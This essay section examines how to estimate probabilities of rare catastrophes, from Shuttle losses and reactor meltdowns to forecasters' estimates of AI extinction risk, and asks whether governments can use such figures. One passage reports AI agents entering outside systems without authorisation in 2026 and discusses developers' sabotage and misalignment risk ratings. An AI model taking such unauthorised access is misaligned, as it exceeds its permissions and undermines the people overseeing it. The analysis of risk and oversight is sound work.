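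NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011, and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of two or more losses was 39 per cent on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, and about one in a million on the managers' figure. But the record doesn't establish that 1 in 100 was exactly right, because the 95 per cent interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20. Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept this, much as they had accepted the eroded seals.

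### Nuclear reactors and precursor events

Nuclear engineers tried to calculate the chance of a meltdown when American power stations had little experience of serious accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, broke accidents into sequences of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that does not start. Its team estimated a probability for each failure, partly from records of similar equipment, and combined them to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

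In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before part of the core at Three Mile Island melted.

American reactors of the kind in the study had then operated for a combined total of roughly 450 years. If the 1 in 20,000 was right, the chance of a meltdown by that time was about 2 per cent. But no other American reactor of this kind has melted down since, and the total is now more than 4,000 reactor-years. One meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years is compatible with any annual rate from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700, which includes the study's figure. The study was more clearly right about how accidents would happen. It had warned that small leaks and human errors mattered more than the large pipe breaks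 that regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with a stuck valve and operators who misread what was happening.

Since 1979 the NRC has also analysed precursor events, which are failures that could have been part of a meltdown. Its analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They count an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The damage had not caused an accident, but the NRC estimated that there had been about a six in a thousand chance of it leading to a meltdown in the preceding year.

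Precursors make a record without catastrophes much more informative. Imagine 100 reactor-years with no meltdown but three precursors, in which the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. The 3/n rule gives only an upper limit of 3 per cent on the annual rate. Adding up the three chances and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of about 1 in 60,000 a year. But this estimate depends on the analysts' model of how the remaining safeguards would have performed, and the absence of meltdowns does not test that model.

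### Scoring assessors on other questions

People who estimate the risk of catastrophe also forecast events that do happen, so one could trust the forecasters with the best records on those events. This assumes that accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to catastrophes.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for unrepeatable events partly by appealing to forecasters' track records. If Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a president a 17 per cent chance of impeachment, he argues, that number is worth more than a made-up one because things the team rates at 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time. He accepts that people should treat their probabilities about AI as more tentative, but still thinks a percentage is the clearest way to express them.

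Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), reply that skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that ordinary scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

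Those numbers are so large because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. Larger exaggerations could be detected with fewer questions. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events. If her forecasts are accurate, about three of the events should happen. If the true probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Organisers could therefore detect exaggeration by asking more questions about unlikely events, but they couldn't be sure that someone who exaggerates the risk of bank failures also exaggerates the risk from AI.

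In the 2022 tournament whose participants underestimated AI progress, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent to human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the various subjects did about equally well overall on the questions answered so far. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction to the other's. The organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-term forecasts, which can be scored without waiting until 2100. But a participant can do well at this by knowing what the others believe, even if all of them are wrong.

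### Scoring the steps on the way

Assessors can instead forecast the steps they think would lead to a catastrophe. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 per cent. The sceptic sees a 1 per cent chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80 per cent chance. If the attack happens, the sceptic will raise her estimate of the existential risk to 1 in 1,000, and the worried person will raise his to 10.2 per cent.

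The sceptic's figures can't all be right. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, already gives 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her total of 1 in a million. Hickman describes the sceptic's change as tenfold, which would take the estimate only to 1 in 100,000, a figure consistent with those steps. Asking for the steps behind an estimate can therefore expose a mistake before anything has happened.

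Once the date for the cyberattack has passed, anyone can score both forecasts. If the attack happens, the worried person's Brier penalty is 0.04 and the sceptic's is 0.98. But these scores provide very little evidence about the worried person's 10 per cent estimate of existential risk. For his figures to be consistent, he must still put that risk at 9.2 per cent if there is no attack, so whether the attack happens hardly affects his estimate.

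Scoring forecasts of the steps works only if the list covers most of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and if people who are right about the early steps tend to be right about the later ones. In the 2022 tournament, much of the disagreement seems to have been about the later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found that the forecasters did not use quantitative models, especially when judging how likely a bad outcome would be once powerful AI existed. Hickman notes that a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview. She doesn't think this discredits the numbers, because people's estimates naturally depend on their knowledge, their experience and how they interpret the world.

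### Counting lesser incidents

Analysts can use lesser incidents to estimate how often a catastrophe should happen if they know how the two are related. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that thousands of small asteroid impacts show how frequency falls with size, so astronomers can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have observed. The NRC's analysts know which pumps and valves prevent a fault from becoming a meltdown. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI system's minor misbehaviour relates to a disaster.

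Investigators can also misjudge precursors because they usually look for them after an accident. If a tank explodes, they will almost certainly find earlier near misses. To learn whether these were useful warnings, they would also have to count near misses at tanks that did not explode.

Before AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026, Anthropic had twice rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low. The ratings covered tampering that could lead to a catastrophe and did not specify how likely an agent was to enter somebody else's systems, so the incidents do not refute them and cannot be used to score them.

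The incidents can still be evidence about the risk of catastrophe if they were more likely under weak safeguards than under strong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's safeguards had a 10 per cent chance of being much weaker than it believed, and that the chance of such an incident within a year was 80 per cent with weak safeguards and 20 per cent with strong ones. After an incident in that year, the chance that the safeguards are weak rises to 31 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 with weak safeguards and 1 in 100,000 with strong ones, the overall risk roughly triples, from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

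It was therefore reasonable for Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August, but how much it should have risen depends on figures like those in this example, and nobody has measured them. Developers may also have fixed the weakness an incident exposed, which would bring the risk back down.

A proper count would need a fixed definition of an incident, a thorough search for unnoticed ones, and the number of tasks in which agents could have caused one. It would have to separate tests from ordinary use, because a test of hacking ability invites attacks that office work does not. Developers could make the next count more useful by publishing a forecast beforehand, such as a 5 per cent chance that one of their agents will enter an outside system without permission in the next six months. This would at least test how well they understand their own agents.

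### Should governments use probabilities of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for giving a probability to a loss of control over AI, though they do not object in principle to giving one to unique events. Past events such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species are too different to supply a base rate and, unlike for asteroids, there is no theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph.

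They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it does not show how large the error is. They find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive, and leave those reasons out because the burden of proof is on governments that want to restrict people's freedom.

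This last argument is about legitimacy as much as accuracy. A government that bans the open release of AI models burdens people who would have used them, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a guess does not provide one, even if it turns out to be right. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

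Critics reply that governments can't avoid judging the probability of a catastrophe. Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, argues that people who refuse to estimate something often end up counting it as zero. Hickman points out that calling a risk "negligible" is already a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay thought policies should also help if the risk is high.

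The critics are right that a decision implies something about probability, but it may not imply much. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $10 trillion loss. A government that compares only costs and benefits should reject it only if the probability of the loss is below 1 in 1,000. Rejecting it therefore implies only an upper limit on the probability, and does not imply even that if the government doubts that the precaution would work or thinks it violates people's rights. The limit may also be badly wrong, because having to make a decision does not make anyone's judgement of probability well calibrated.

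A lack of knowledge does not determine a probability either. Alexander argues that someone who knows nothing should put the chance that AI destroys the world at 50 per cent, and that people who find this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the 50 per cent depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, and dividing it into destruction, transformation and little change would give 33 per cent. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticises a related habit of giving an implausible claim a probability such as 1 per cent, without substantial new evidence, and then pointing out how much is at stake. If the stakes are high enough, almost any probability above zero will seem to justify drastic action.

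Numbers can still reveal disagreements that words would hide. Lina Khan, while chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve the label for people with estimates about a thousand times lower, use this to show that the public can't interpret such figures. But if she had only called herself an optimist, they would not have learned how far her estimate was from what they meant by the word.

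In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, so she knows that between one and four faces have a star. If she assumes that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the ones she has seen, she will put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but someone given only that figure couldn't tell that she hasn't seen half of the die.

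An estimate of 25 per cent for extinction could hide a similar difference. One expert might have 25 per cent certainty that it will happen and 75 per cent that it will not. Another might have 0.1 per cent certainty that it will happen, 0.3 per cent that it will not, and no idea about the other 99.6 per cent. Both would estimate 25 per cent because their certainty is split in the same one-to-three ratio. But the second expert has far more to learn, and an official who knew this might pay for research before doing anything irreversible. An official who had to act now would still have to judge which probability to use, since the second expert's evidence would be compatible with anything from 0.1 to 99.7 per cent.
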